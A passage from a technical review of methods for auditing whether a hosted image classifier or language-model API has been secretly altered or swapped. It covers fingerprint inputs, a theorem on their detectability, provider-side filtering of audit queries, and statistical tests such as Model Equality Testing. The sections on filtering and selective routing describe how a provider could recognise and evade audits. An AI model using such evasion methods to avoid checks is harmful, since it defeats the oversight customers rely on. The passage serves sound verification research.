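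He and colleagues tested the method on four attacks, using only the top label. One put a backdoor into a face-recognition model. Two retrained a traffic-sign classifier on bad data, one to make it misread stop signs as anything else and the other to make it misread them as "speed limit 100". The fourth compressed a small photo classifier to a quarter of its size. With three images, the method missed the backdoor and the two traffic-sign attacks in at most 0.01% of trials. Compression was harder to detect. The method missed it in 48.93% of trials with one image, 4.72% with three and 0.04% with eight.

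SSF images had the largest advantage over ordinary photographs in detecting the "speed limit 100" attack. To miss it only once in 100 million trials, the firm would need 309 ordinary photographs but only three SSF images, 103 times fewer. For a miss rate of 1%, it would need 77 photographs or two SSF images. To detect compression, it would need 10 to 16 times fewer SSF images than photographs at every miss rate He and colleagues tried.

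They also report no false positives. That result rests on deterministic inference, so it fails if a rounding difference between chips changes a label.

The evidence that a provider wouldn't notice the images is much weaker. He and colleagues require a fingerprint to be "hard to spot" and show pairs of pictures that look nearly the same. But their plot of the search shows that as sensitivity rises, the image looks less like the original photograph and artifacts appear. In one set of faces, the finished images were noticeably brighter. More importantly, *VerIDeep* excludes any provider that interferes with how the model runs, and suggests protected hardware for that problem. Selective answering is this kind of interference, so the 2019 detection rates don't cover it.

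He and colleagues tested whether the provider could evade the check by making its own SSF images and retraining the altered model on them. The retraining made the alteration easier to detect. With one test image, the miss rate for the first traffic-sign attack fell from 12.26% to 4.82%. Wang and colleagues later evaded the check far more successfully with leaked SSF images and their correct labels, so the outcome probably depends on how the provider trains. The provider didn't try to recognize test images as they arrived in either experiment.

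### Closer to the boundary

SSF measures how much the scores change, but a customer with label-only access can't see the scores. Many later methods, like PublicCheck, therefore look for images close to a boundary between classes.

In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan compared three ways to make markers for models that read handwritten digits. They filled images with random black and white pixels, picked real digits whose label changed when they added noise to the model's weights, and altered real digits just enough to cross the boundary between two labels. Ordinary digits changed label less than 2% of the time when someone compressed, retrained or otherwise altered the model. The digits pushed across a boundary did best overall, with up to 86% changing label in one test. The random images came second, although they don't look like handwriting. Le Merrer and Trédan hoped to avoid attention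 mainly by sending few queries.

Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, introduced IBSF, which looks for points where several classes meet. At a point where $K$ classes are equally likely, the model gives each a probability of $1/K$. The entropy of that prediction, a measure of uncertainty, is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{1}{K}\log\frac{1}{K} = \log K ,$$

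which grows with $K$. Bai and colleagues argue that sensitivity to tampering grows in the same way, provided that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction. Their proof shows less than it seems to. Under that assumption the effect of the tamper cancels out of the formula, so an unaltered model would get the same value of $\log K$.

Their experiments are more convincing. They tested an attack that changes the model's answer for one chosen picture. A single IBSF image detected it in 35.7% of tests when the image lay where two classes meet, and in 65.2% when it lay where ten do. With five images and enough classes, the method detected every attack they tried. IBSF images were also faster to make, which matters to a firm that can use each image only once. For one network of 25.6 million parameters, an SSF image took 141 seconds, a PublicCheck image took 17 and an IBSF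 image took about four.

Hoque and colleagues describe two more methods for classifiers. SDBF searches for steep boundaries, where the scores change quickly. MiSentry creates a set of altered models in advance and searches for images that they classify differently from the original. It also keeps the model's uncertainty about each image within the range found for ordinary photographs. The images are therefore meant to pass as ordinary in how the model responds to them, as well as in how they look to a person.

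Bai and colleagues' threat model allows that the provider may detect test images, but their experiment tested retraining instead, as He and colleagues' had. They gave the provider 1,000 IBSF images and let it train the altered model to label them correctly. The model then passed the test on those images, but the detection rate on new ones fell by only about 10%. As evidence that test images are hard to recognize, they offered example pictures in which the changes are hard to see.

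Language models need a different check because their answers vary. *ESF* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2025) stores the tokens that the original model could produce at chosen positions in the answer under common sampling settings. If the hosted model returns any other token at one of those positions, the customer concludes that someone has altered the model.

ESF also needs a way to find sensitive prompts without computing the SSF objective, which takes a great deal of computation for a large language model. The equation for inactive neurons implies that the gradient of a score with respect to its last-layer weights is the vector $h$ that enters the layer, so the gradient's squared length is $\|h\|^2$. ESF therefore looks for prompts that make $h$ as long as possible. The paper reports that five prompts detected at least 99.2% of cases of fine-tuning, compression and backdoors.

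A customer needs the original weights to make these prompts. The customer must also know the sampling settings, because an honest provider that allows rarer tokens could fail the check. Hoque and colleagues mention RESF (regularized-entropy-sensitive fingerprinting) as a second method for language models.

### Why sensitivity helps the provider

Every method in this family searches for inputs whose answers change more often than those of ordinary inputs when the provider alters the model. In their preprint, Hoque and colleagues prove that this difference limits how well the inputs can pass for ordinary ones.

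Let $T$ be a distribution of altered models, and let $s_T(x)$ be the probability that image $x$ changes label when someone draws a model from $T$. Write $P_F$ for the distribution of test images and $P_G$ for that of ordinary ones. The excess sensitivity is the difference in the average rate of label changes:

$$D = \bar{s}_F - \bar{s}_G ,$$

where $\bar{s}_F$ is the average of $s_T(x)$ over test images and $\bar{s}_G$ is its average over ordinary ones.

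In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, IBSF images changed label 45.8% of the time and ordinary images 7.1%, so $D$ was 0.387.

The total variation distance measures how different two distributions are. It is the largest gap between the probabilities that they assign to the same set $A$ of images:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \max_A |P_F(A) - P_G(A)| .$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The theorem makes two claims:

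$$\mathrm{TV} \ge |D| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{BA}_{\text{best}} \ge \frac{1+|D|}{2} .$$

Balanced accuracy (BA) is the average of the share of test images that a detector flags and the share of ordinary images that it does not flag. Random guessing gives 50%.

Hoque and colleagues prove the theorem by citing two standard results, but the full argument is short. For any threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let $A_t$ be the set of images with $s_T(x) \ge t$. The average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve showing how often it reaches each threshold. Therefore

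$$D = \int_0^1 \left[P_F(A_t) - P_G(A_t)\right] dt .$$

The term in brackets can never be larger in size than TV, and the interval has length 1, so $|D| \le \mathrm{TV}$.

For the second claim, suppose a detector flags the images in some set $A$. It is right about test images with probability $P_F(A)$ and about ordinary images with probability $1 - P_G(A)$. Its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1 + P_F(A) - P_G(A)}{2} .$$

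The best choice of $A$ makes the difference in the numerator equal to TV, and TV is at least $|D|$.

For IBSF, this means some detector has a balanced accuracy of at least $(1 + 0.387)/2$, or 69.3%. The proof does not use pixel values, so making the images look more natural to people lowers this figure only if it also lowers $D$. If test images were indistinguishable from ordinary ones, $D$ would be zero and the customer could just as well send ordinary photographs.

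The theorem limits the difference between the two rates, not their ratio, which leaves a designer some room. For a method with a $D$ of 0.05, the theorem guarantees a balanced accuracy of only 52.5%. Against the average tamper in the experiments, the method's images would change label 12.1% of the time instead of 7.1%, a modest gain. But when Hoque and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer, 0.24% of ordinary labels changed. Five extra percentage points would raise that to 5.24% and cut the number of queries by a factor of about 22. The theorem therefore allows a nearly hidden test to be far better than ordinary images at finding small changes, as long as it is only slightly more sensitive to every other kind of change, but no one has yet shown how to build such a test.

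### What filtering does to the number of queries

The detectors that Hoque and colleagues built did far better than the lower bound of 69.3%, which by itself would not worry a customer much. The researchers tested SSF, IBSF, SDBF, PublicCheck and MiSentry on three types of network, each trained on three sets of images, one of them German traffic signs. For each of the nine pairs of network and image set, they made 30 altered models, 270 in total. The detectors learned from examples how each method's images differ statistically from ordinary ones, mainly in how the model processes them.

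When the provider knew the method, the average AUC was between 0.989 and 1.000. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a random test image a higher score than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. MiSentry's test images were the hardest to recognize, but the detector still flagged 96.1% of them, along with 4.8% of ordinary images.

A test image now reveals a tamper only if it escapes the detector and also changes label. If the detector flags a share $d$ of test images and a share $S_F$ change label, and the two are independent, the probability is

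$$p = (1-d)\,S_F .$$

For PublicCheck this gives $0.0189 \times 29.35\%$, or about 0.55%. The measured figure was lower, at 0.38%, and it was also lower than predicted for the other methods where any label change got through. The images that escape detection tend to be the less sensitive ones, which fits the theorem.

Hoque and colleagues then calculated how many images a customer must send to have a 95% chance of seeing at least ten changed labels.

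| Test images | Labels changed without filtering | Excess sensitivity $D$ | Labels changed with filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 45.76% | 0.387 | 0.0163% | 96,400 |
| SDBF | 49.36% | 0.423 | at most 0.0022% | at least 708,000 |
| SSF | 12.99% | 0.059 | 0.0104% | 151,400 |
| PublicCheck | 29.35% | 0.223 | 0.3844% | 4,082 |
| MiSentry | 20.80% | 0.137 | 0.6059% | 2,589 |
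| Ordinary images | 7.10% | 0 | 7.01% | 221 |

Without a filter, a customer using IBSF would see ten changed labels after an average of 22 images, compared with 141 when using ordinary images. With a filter, even the best of the five methods needs more than ten times as many queries as using ordinary images.

Requiring ten changed labels is cautious, since one is enough if the classifier is deterministic. But the comparison hardly depends on this choice. By the same formula, a customer who needs one changed label would have to send 42 ordinary images or 493 MiSentry images.

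The largest numbers in the table are the least certain. The detector flagged all 4,500 SDBF images, so Hoque and colleagues could only calculate a lower bound. They counted each image 30 times, once for every altered model, but these are not independent trials, because a flagged image gives the customer no information about any of the 30 models. Counting each image once gives a lower bound of roughly 48,000, if images that escaped would change label as often as the rest. The IBSF and SSF figures are also uncertain, because only about five and ten of their images escaped. The PublicCheck and MiSentry estimates are more reliable, because about 85 and 177 escaped. These uncertainties are far too small to close the gap with 221.

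The figure of 221 averages over crude and subtle changes to the model, so it understates how many ordinary images a customer would need to detect the subtle ones. When the last layer is fine-tuned, the customer would need more than 4,000 on average to see ten changed outputs.

SSF performed surprisingly badly even before filtering. Its images changed label less often than ordinary ones under four of the six kinds of tampering, including quantization and pruning. In He and colleagues' own tests, a single SSF image detected compression about half the time. Hoque and colleagues used different networks and an adapted version of the published code, and it isn't clear which change explains the difference. They also had to write their own versions of SDBF and MiSentry, and the originals might do somewhat better.

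SSF also shows that the theorem explains only part of the result. Its $D$ of 0.059 guarantees a balanced accuracy of 52.9%, but the detector reached 99.8%. Hoque and colleagues conclude that much of the signal comes from side effects of how the images are made. This is encouraging for customers because a new method might avoid those side effects, even though it could not avoid the bound.

### When the provider expects the wrong method

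A detector trained on images from one method may do poorly on images from another. In the most favorable case for the customer, a detector trained on MiSentry images flagged only 24.9% of PublicCheck images. The customer then needed 66 queries to get ten changed labels, compared with 221 using ordinary images.

Hoque and colleagues treat this as an exception, but their figures suggest that PublicCheck keeps an advantage more often than that. Test images reveal tampering more often than ordinary ones when $(1-d)S_F$ exceeds the roughly 7% of ordinary images that change label. The provider would have to flag about 76% of PublicCheck's test images to cancel this advantage, but detectors trained on the other four methods flagged only 54.4%. If escaping the detector and changing label were independent, about 13% of PublicCheck images would still reveal the tampering, nearly twice the rate for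 ordinary images.

The other methods gain less from a provider's ignorance. The detectors flagged 65.7% of MiSentry's test queries, close to the customer's break-even point of about 66%. SSF, IBSF and SDBF get no protection. Detectors that had never seen their images still flagged 98% to 100% of them, probably because the three methods make images in similar ways.

PublicCheck's results also varied widely between datasets. Detectors trained on other methods flagged fewer than 17% of PublicCheck's images on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, but between 84% and 94% on traffic signs. So the traffic-sign firm would lose the advantage even if the provider had never seen PublicCheck.

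A provider doesn't need to know which published method a customer has chosen, because it can train a detector on all of them. When Hoque and colleagues did this, the combined detector flagged 98.7% of PublicCheck images and 90.8% of MiSentry images, well above both break-even points.

### Making the images harder to recognize

To keep its images inconspicuous to the model, MiSentry limits how unusual the model's uncertainty about an image may be. Hoque and colleagues tightened this limit in steps on one network trained on ImageNet to test whether a stricter limit would help.

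| Limit on uncertainty | Images flagged | Labels changed without filtering | Labels changed with filtering (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | 95.0% | 26.8% | 1.3% |
| Default | 91.0% | 24.0% | 2.2% |
| Tightest | 72.4% | 17.6% | 4.9% |

The last column applies the formula $(1-d)S_F$ to their figures. The stricter images are less sensitive, as Hoque and colleagues stress, but against a provider that filters, the customer seems to gain from using them, because the share of images that reveal the tampering more than triples. That share is still below the 7% average for ordinary images, though that average covers all nine pairs and this test covers only one.

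Hoque and colleagues then designed a stealthier method, MAZE. Like MiSentry, it starts with ordinary photographs and searches for changes to them that make altered models disagree with the original. It also requires the model's internal values to stay close to those for ordinary images, and it rejects images unusually near a boundary.

MAZE was harder to recognize. A detector built for it flagged 60.5% of its images, compared with at least 96.1% for the other five methods. Part of this gap arose because MAZE found no acceptable change in 26.2% of cases and returned the original photograph. The detector flagged 76.4% of the images that MAZE did modify.

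The modified MAZE images had also lost almost all their extra sensitivity. They changed label 7.19% of the time, against 7.095% for ordinary images. To get ten changed labels, a customer would need 216 modified images if the provider let every one through, compared with 221 ordinary images after allowing for filtering. If the provider flags 76.4% of the modified images, the customer would need about 590 on average, compared with 143 ordinary images. MAZE is therefore worse than using ordinary images against a provider that knows the method.

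A stealthy method with different constraints might balance stealth and sensitivity better than MAZE does. MAZE rejects the images nearest to a boundary, which are the most likely to change label, and this partly explains its low sensitivity. Its results also varied. The detector flagged 99.2% of MAZE's images on one network and 23.8% on another, and MAZE's rate of label changes ranged from 3.06% to 12.96%. Hoque and colleagues limit their conclusions to the methods, networks, datasets and tampers they tested, and to close variants.

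Their detectors ignored timing and account history and judged each image separately. A real provider could combine evidence across images, since several mildly unusual images from one account are more suspicious than one.

### Do the same limits apply to prompts?

The theorem applies to language models too, because its proof works for any kind of input and any check that flags an altered model with some probability. The bound still holds if a customer replaces "the image changes label" with "the answer contains an unacceptable token". If test prompts expose altered models more often than everyday prompts do, the provider has some way to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

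Hoque and colleagues tested only image classifiers, so how well a provider could do this in practice is unknown for ESF and RESF. $D$ may be large or small for these prompts, and SSF shows that a small value does not guarantee safety. Zhang, Li and Wang have already shown, with their filter for LLMmap's test prompts, that other specially made prompts can be easy to recognize.

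## How much do ordinary queries reveal?

A provider that tries to filter out test queries cannot recognize ordinary queries as tests. But most answers to ordinary queries stay the same after tampering, so a customer has to send more queries. For an image classifier, a formula gives the number needed. A language model's answers vary even when nobody has altered it, so a customer needs a statistical test to detect tampering.

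### Ordinary photographs

The formula for markers also works for ordinary photographs. If tampering changes the model's labels for a share $p$ of them, testing $n$ photographs chosen at random detects it with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

In Hoque and colleagues' experiments, $p$ averaged 7.01% after allowing for the few ordinary images that the provider's filter flags by mistake. At that rate, 42 photographs have a 95% chance of producing at least one wrong label, which is all the traffic-sign firm needs.

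That average covers six kinds of tampering whose results vary widely. The table shows the formula's result for each kind, using the shares of changed labels that Hoque and colleagues measured without a filter.

| Tamper | Labels changed | Chance that 42 photographs expose it | Photographs needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 21.09% | over 99.9% | 13 |
| Pruning | 11.61% | 99.4% | 25 |
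| Backdoor, trigger absent | 6.44% | 93.9% | 46 |
| Flipped bits | 2.33% | 62.8% | 128 |
| One chosen image redirected | 0.86% | 30.4% | 347 |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 0.24% | 9.6% | 1,247 |

If all six kinds of tampering were equally common, 42 photographs would expose about 66% of tampers, well short of 95%. Crude compression raises the average $p$, but the firm gains nothing from catching the same tamper more than once. The rates also vary within each row. The quantization row covers 8 bits down to 4, so 13 photographs would not reliably expose the mildest version.

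The firm can also learn from a run of correct labels. Setting $(1-p)^n$ equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, so after 1,000 correct labels the firm can be 95% confident that the tamper, if there is one, changes fewer than about 0.3% of such photographs. A sensitive fingerprint can't provide this limit, because its images don't represent the traffic. The limit applies only to photographs like the ones the firm sent, so the backdoor could still be there if none of the 1,000 showed a stop sign with a yellow sticker.

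### Why text needs a statistical test

Suppose the rented language model, when prompted to name a color, returns "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while an altered copy returns "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%. Both models can return either color, so a single reply isn't enough to identify the altered copy. The customer has to collect many replies and judge whether their frequencies differ from the original model's by more than chance would explain.

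Longer answers make it harder to compare how often each answer appears. Each Llama-3 token comes from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are 128,256⁵⁰ possible 50-token answers. Even two samples from the unaltered model may have no answer in common. A test for text therefore has to measure how similar the answers are.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat the problem as a two-sample test, a standard way to check whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The customer sends each prompt several times to both the API and a reference model. The starting assumption, or null hypothesis, is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution. If the two sets differ too much, the customer rejects this hypothesis and flags the provider.

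To measure how far apart they are, the customer first needs a way to compare two answers. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which both have the same token:

$$k(y,y') = \sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y'_i\},$$

where $L$ is the maximum length. The distance between the reference distribution $P$ and the provider's distribution $Q$ is then

$$\mathrm{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k].$$

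MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. The first term is the average similarity between two reference answers, the second between two provider answers, and the third between a reference answer and a provider answer. If the reference and the provider run the same model, the three averages are equal and the distance is zero.

In the color example, two reference answers match with probability $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two answers from the copy match with probability 0.52, and a reference answer matches an answer from the copy with probability 0.56. The distance is $0.68 + 0.52 - 2(0.56) = 0.08$.

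With real samples, the distance is seldom exactly zero even for an honest provider. The customer can pool the answers, split them at random into two new groups and recompute the distance. After repeating this many times, the customer flags the provider if the original distance is larger than 95% of the reshuffled ones, which keeps the false-positive rate at 5%.

Counting matching positions works well with small samples, but it can miss some differences completely. Suppose the reference model answers "yes, sir" half the time and "no, madam" the other half, while the altered model answers "yes, madam" and "no, sir" equally often. Both models produce the same words at the same rates in each position, so the distance is zero. Other ways of comparing answers would eventually detect any difference, but they need much more data. Gao and colleagues found that the simple count performed best against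 the changes they tried.

The simulations used 25 prompts, each a fragment of a Wikipedia article in one of five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. With ten answers per prompt (250 in total), the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantization and watermarking. (A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that lets a company recognize its own model's text.) The test was much worse at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference that hardly matters to most customers. It detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia.

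A complete change of model was easier to detect. To compare models with different vocabularies, Gao and colleagues counted matching characters instead of tokens. The test detected every swap among 13 models in every trial, except swaps within the Llama family. It distinguished Llama-3.1-8B from Llama-3.1-70B only 75% of the time. A provider in the rented case would find this swap especially tempting, since the smaller model needs about a ninth of the memory. A second independent audit would raise the customer's chance of catching the swap to about 94%, but would also nearly double the chance of a false alarm.

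### The audit of 31 endpoints

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered four Llama models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. They accepted both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of each model as honest, so an endpoint had to differ from both to fail. They set the false-positive rate at 1%, repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint only if at least half the repetitions rejected it.

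Eleven endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. A 1% false-positive rate can't account for this many failures. Five of the 11 served 70-billion-parameter models. Auditing with Wikipedia prompts cost $0.14 for the most expensive endpoint, Llama-3-70B on Microsoft's Azure.

A provider can fail the test without having used a cheaper model. The distance between Perplexity's Llama-3-8B and the reference was 0.03, about the same as the distance between Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. But the published samples suggest a more ordinary cause. When asked to continue a passage about a book on horror films, the reference model gave publishers and dates that varied from sample to sample, while all three samples from Perplexity gave St. Martin's Press and 1988. Gao and colleagues conclude that Perplexity's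 answers were less random than they should have been. A provider running the right weights could cause this by ignoring the temperature the customer asked for.

Passing the test doesn't establish much either. Together.ai had disclosed that it used quantization, yet the test flagged none of its endpoints. Either those endpoints ran at full precision or the test missed the difference. (Liang declares in the paper that he co-founded Together.ai.) The distance also explained only about 39% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints on programming tasks.

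For a closed model, a customer can run the same test by sampling the official API instead of a local copy. Zhang and colleagues did this for eight model configurations at three resellers, with questions from four benchmarks. They warn that a pass doesn't certify the service, because the test covers only the questions sampled.

### The Rank-Based Uniformity Test

Model Equality Testing requires sending each prompt several times, which may attract attention. Zhu and colleagues designed the Rank-Based Uniformity Test to avoid this. The customer sends each prompt to the provider once and generates many answers to it with a local reference copy of the model. The customer then ranks each API answer among the local ones and checks whether the ranks are spread evenly. The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

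The reference copy scores every answer, local or not. At each position, it lists all possible next tokens from most to least probable, and $k_t$ is the place on that list of the token that the answer actually contains. For an answer of $T$ tokens, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log k_t .$$

An answer that always takes the most probable token scores zero, and less expected wording scores higher.

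The percentile $r$ of the provider's answer is the share of local answers that score lower. If some local answers have the same score as the provider's, a random fraction of them also counts toward that share.

An honest provider's percentiles spread evenly because each of its answers is drawn from the reference distribution. Each answer's score is therefore equally likely to fall in any tenth of the local scores.

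Suppose, for example, that the customer generates 20 local answers per prompt instead of the 100 used in the real test. The API's answer to the first prompt has three tokens, which the reference copy ranks first, third and second. The answer's score is $(\log 1 + \log 3 + \log 2)/3 = 0.60$. That is higher than 15 of the 20 local scores, so its percentile is 0.75.

One percentile means little, since an honest provider will exceed 0.75 a quarter of the time. The customer tries four more prompts and sorts the five results: 0.55, 0.75, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they are from an even spread:

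$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(r_{(i)} - e_i)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}.$$

Here $r_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest percentile, and $e_i = (i - 0.5)/n$ is the value it would have if the percentiles were evenly spread. For five prompts, those values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The provider's results give $\omega^2 = 0.55$, above the 5% threshold of about 0.44, so the customer flags the provider. Another provider, with percentiles of 0.15, 0.35, 0.45, 0.75 and 0.85, would score 0.03 and pass.

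Bruckner describes the test as assuming access to log-probabilities, but the customer's own copy supplies them all, including those for the provider's text.

The score reduces a whole answer to one number, so two models can write different text and still produce the same distribution of scores. An ideal score would give every possible answer its own value, but Zhu and colleagues consider that infeasible. They tried five candidates and chose the average log-rank because it separated altered models from originals best. They also derive that, under a simplified model of word frequencies, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many prompts.

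### How well the rank test works

The table below uses the score introduced earlier for the 4-bit Gemma model. Random flagging would score about 0.05. Both tests sent 100 queries to the provider. The rank test used 100 prompts once each, and Model Equality Testing used ten prompts ten times each.

| Tamper | Rank test | Model Equality Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B at 4 bits | 0.642 | 0.625 |
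| Mistral-7B at 4 bits | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 4 bits | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B at 8 bits | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Hidden prompts that remove safety limits | 0.858 to 0.895 | 0.753 to 0.816 |

The rank test also did better when Zhu and colleagues replaced the model with another or fine-tuned it. Its lead on quantization was less consistent. On math and programming prompts, it beat Model Equality Testing in six of the eight cases where quantization was detectable at all, although Zhu and colleagues count seven.

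Neither test reliably finds 8-bit copies in this table. Yet Gao and colleagues report that their test, Model Equality Testing, was strong against 8-bit quantization and every other change except 16-bit weights. Several differences could explain the gap. Gao and colleagues collected 250 answers of up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1 and compared tokens. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 answers of up to 30 tokens at a temperature of 0.5 and compared characters, which makes the test less powerful. Zhu and colleagues' score also includes cases where the provider altered only part of the traffic. A renter worried about 8-bit copies should therefore plan for several hundred longer answers, and should treat a pass on 100 short ones as weak evidence.

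Zhu and colleagues also tried both tests on live services. They ran each test 500 times and counted an endpoint as different from the reference if more than half the runs flagged it. The rank test flagged Llama-3.2-3B in 96.2% of runs at Nebius and 98.8% at Novita, and Model Equality Testing gave nearly the same rates. Both services clearly differed from the reference, though these results don't identify the cause.

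Gemma-2-9B at Nebius is a less clear case. The rank test flagged it in 31.2% of runs, which counts as a pass under the researchers' rule. But the test flagged the same model on a different graphics chip in only 6.0% of runs. The rate at Nebius is about five times as high, which suggests a small but real difference. A customer who ran the test once would probably have seen a pass.

### Asking for one word

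A provider's answer to a prompt is most informative when the model strongly favors certain answers. Language models are bad at choosing at random, so Bruckner can identify them by their one-word answers to trivial requests.

When asked for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times. Claude Sonnet 5 most often answered 47 and Llama 3.3 most often answered 53, while GPT-4o gave various answers, including 37, 42 and 57. Across all tasks and models, the most common answer made up a median of 71% of replies.

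Bruckner measures the difference between two sets of frequencies $p$ and $q$ with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p,q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},$$

where $H$ is entropy in bits. It is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the two models never give the same answer. He averages it over his 40 combinations of task and language.

In July 2026 he collected 326,047 responses from 165 models. To estimate an audit's error rates, he split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves. This gave 165 honest comparisons, between two halves from the same model, which should match, and 27,060 dishonest ones, between halves from different models, which should not. These comparisons produced the error rates reported earlier, 7.3% for each kind of error with all 40 combinations.

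That figure is probably optimistic for a real audit. The two halves came from the same weeks and the same mix of providers, whereas a customer compares one provider's answers with a reference collected elsewhere. As described earlier, accuracy fell when the reference came from another provider.

The 7.3% also applies only to whole substitutions. All the dishonest comparisons were between different models, and none used a quantized or fine-tuned copy of the claimed one. Bruckner argues that the method should be sensitive to quantization but doesn't measure this. A shift like the one in the color example, from 80% "blue" to 60%, gives a divergence of only 0.035. Two halves of the same model's answers differed by 0.140 at the median because the samples were small, so a customer could easily mistake a change of 0.035 for noise.

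Ten of the 34 pairs of providers that served the same model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. The widest gap, 0.716, was between Cloudflare's and Parasail's versions of Llama-3.2-3B. GPT-4 on Azure and GPT-4 from OpenAI were 0.392 apart. The median distance between different models was 0.463, so the two GPT-4 services were closer than most pairs of different models, though still suspiciously far apart. Bruckner therefore overstates the result when he writes that the ten pairs differ more than two distinct models typically do. He lists updated weights, permitted quantization and caching as innocent explanations for the differences.

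### Are these questions ordinary traffic?

A single request for a random color is probably "indistinguishable from ordinary traffic", as Bruckner describes his questions, since people do ask chatbots such things. But an audit sends 240 such requests, all with the same system prompt requiring a one-word answer, a limit of 16 tokens, a temperature of 1 and an instruction to switch off reasoning. The provider sees these settings with every request, and few customers would use that combination hundreds of times, however they worded the question.

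The census data show that a server can easily detect repetition. For 13.4% of the requests, the server reported that part of the prompt was already in its cache. The cache was only meant to save computation, but a provider could use the same records to look for audits.

A customer can hide the audit better by spreading the questions over a month, at eight a day. The customer can also vary the settings slightly, as long as the reference answers use the same settings. But a provider that filters queries can still look for the kind of question the audit uses.

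The Wikipedia prompts in Model Equality Testing have the same weakness, because the test sends each one ten times with identical wording. Gao and colleagues designed the test so that customers could use their own tasks, and some customers repeat prompts in normal use. A company that asks for five versions of the same product description already produces suitable samples. For everyone else, the rank test comes closest to ordinary traffic, since it sends real chat prompts and never needs to repeat one. Zhu and colleagues didn't test it against a provider that knows the method, but they note that such a provider could try to predict which prompts would give unusual scores and send only those to the original model.

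### Recognizing a substitute from a single answer

Cai and colleagues tested two ways a customer might identify the model from one reply, without statistics, when a provider replaces the model for all its traffic.

The simplest query asks the model its name. This can catch a careless provider, but a dishonest one can use the system prompt to make any model give the expected name. It also can't reveal a compressed copy, which gives the same name as the original because both come from the same training. According to Zhu and colleagues, who draw on results from Cai and colleagues, name questions miss differences in size, version and precision.

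The other way is to train a text classifier on answers from the original and from the suspected substitute, then use it to classify new answers. To collect the training examples, the customer has to guess the substitute in advance, which the two statistical tests don't require. Accuracy is about 98% for unrelated models, 80% for different sizes of the same model and 50%, no better than chance, for 8-bit copies.

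A weak classifier can still be useful if the customer combines many answers. Suppose it mistakes the original model for the substitute as often as the reverse, and the customer wants to catch a substitute at least 80% of the time while wrongly flagging at most 5% of honest providers. At 98% accuracy, one answer is enough. At 80%, the customer needs four answers and should flag the provider if the classifier attributes at least three to the substitute. At 52%, the customer would need nearly 1,000, and at exactly 50% no number would be enough. Results near 50% show that single answers reveal almost nothing about an 8-bit copy, but they don't rule out a slight difference that a large sample would expose, such as the one Gao and colleagues detected by pooling 250 answers.

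Cai and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025 and reached a harsher conclusion. In the new abstract, they call software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and say that tests on text need many queries and fail against subtle substitutions. They are also more pessimistic about log-probabilities than in the April version, arguing that small numerical differences between runs in production defeat methods that rely on log-probabilities.

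For text, this is fair for 8-bit copies but too strong when the provider substitutes a different model. A customer who sends 250 ordinary prompts to an endpoint where the provider has swapped in an unrelated model will almost certainly notice, unless the provider acts to hide the swap.

The claim about log-probabilities is compatible with Chauvin and colleagues' experiments, in which a log-probability test detected the loss of one weight in 1,024, because the two results concern different comparisons. Chauvin and colleagues follow one endpoint over time and average out its random fluctuations, so even a small lasting shift becomes detectable. A renter who compares a provider's log-probabilities with those from a local copy must also deal with a constant difference, because the two run on different chips and software. Averaging doesn't remove that difference, which can mask small tampering.

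## What if only some answers are altered?

Most of the query counts so far assume that one altered model answers every request. A provider can also send some requests to the original model and the rest to the altered one. Zhu and colleagues write $q(x)$ for the chance that the altered model answers prompt $x$. This chance may depend on the prompt and on past traffic, and a provider could also make it depend on the account. Cai and colleagues add that a sophisticated provider might lower $q$ when incoming queries look like an audit.

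The tamper's reach, $R$, is the average of $q(x)$ over ordinary queries. A reach of 10% can mean that the provider serves the altered model at random on one request in ten, that it always serves it to one customer in ten, or that it alters every answer on topics that make up a tenth of the traffic. Extra queries help detection a great deal in the first case but may not help at all in the other two.

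### Random mixing

Suppose the provider sends each of the traffic-sign firm's photographs to the altered classifier with probability $q$, whatever the photograph shows. The firm gets a wrong label only if the altered classifier receives the photograph and also disagrees with the original about it. If the two disagree on a share $p$ of photographs, the chance of a wrong label is $qp$, and the number of photographs needed for confidence $c$ becomes

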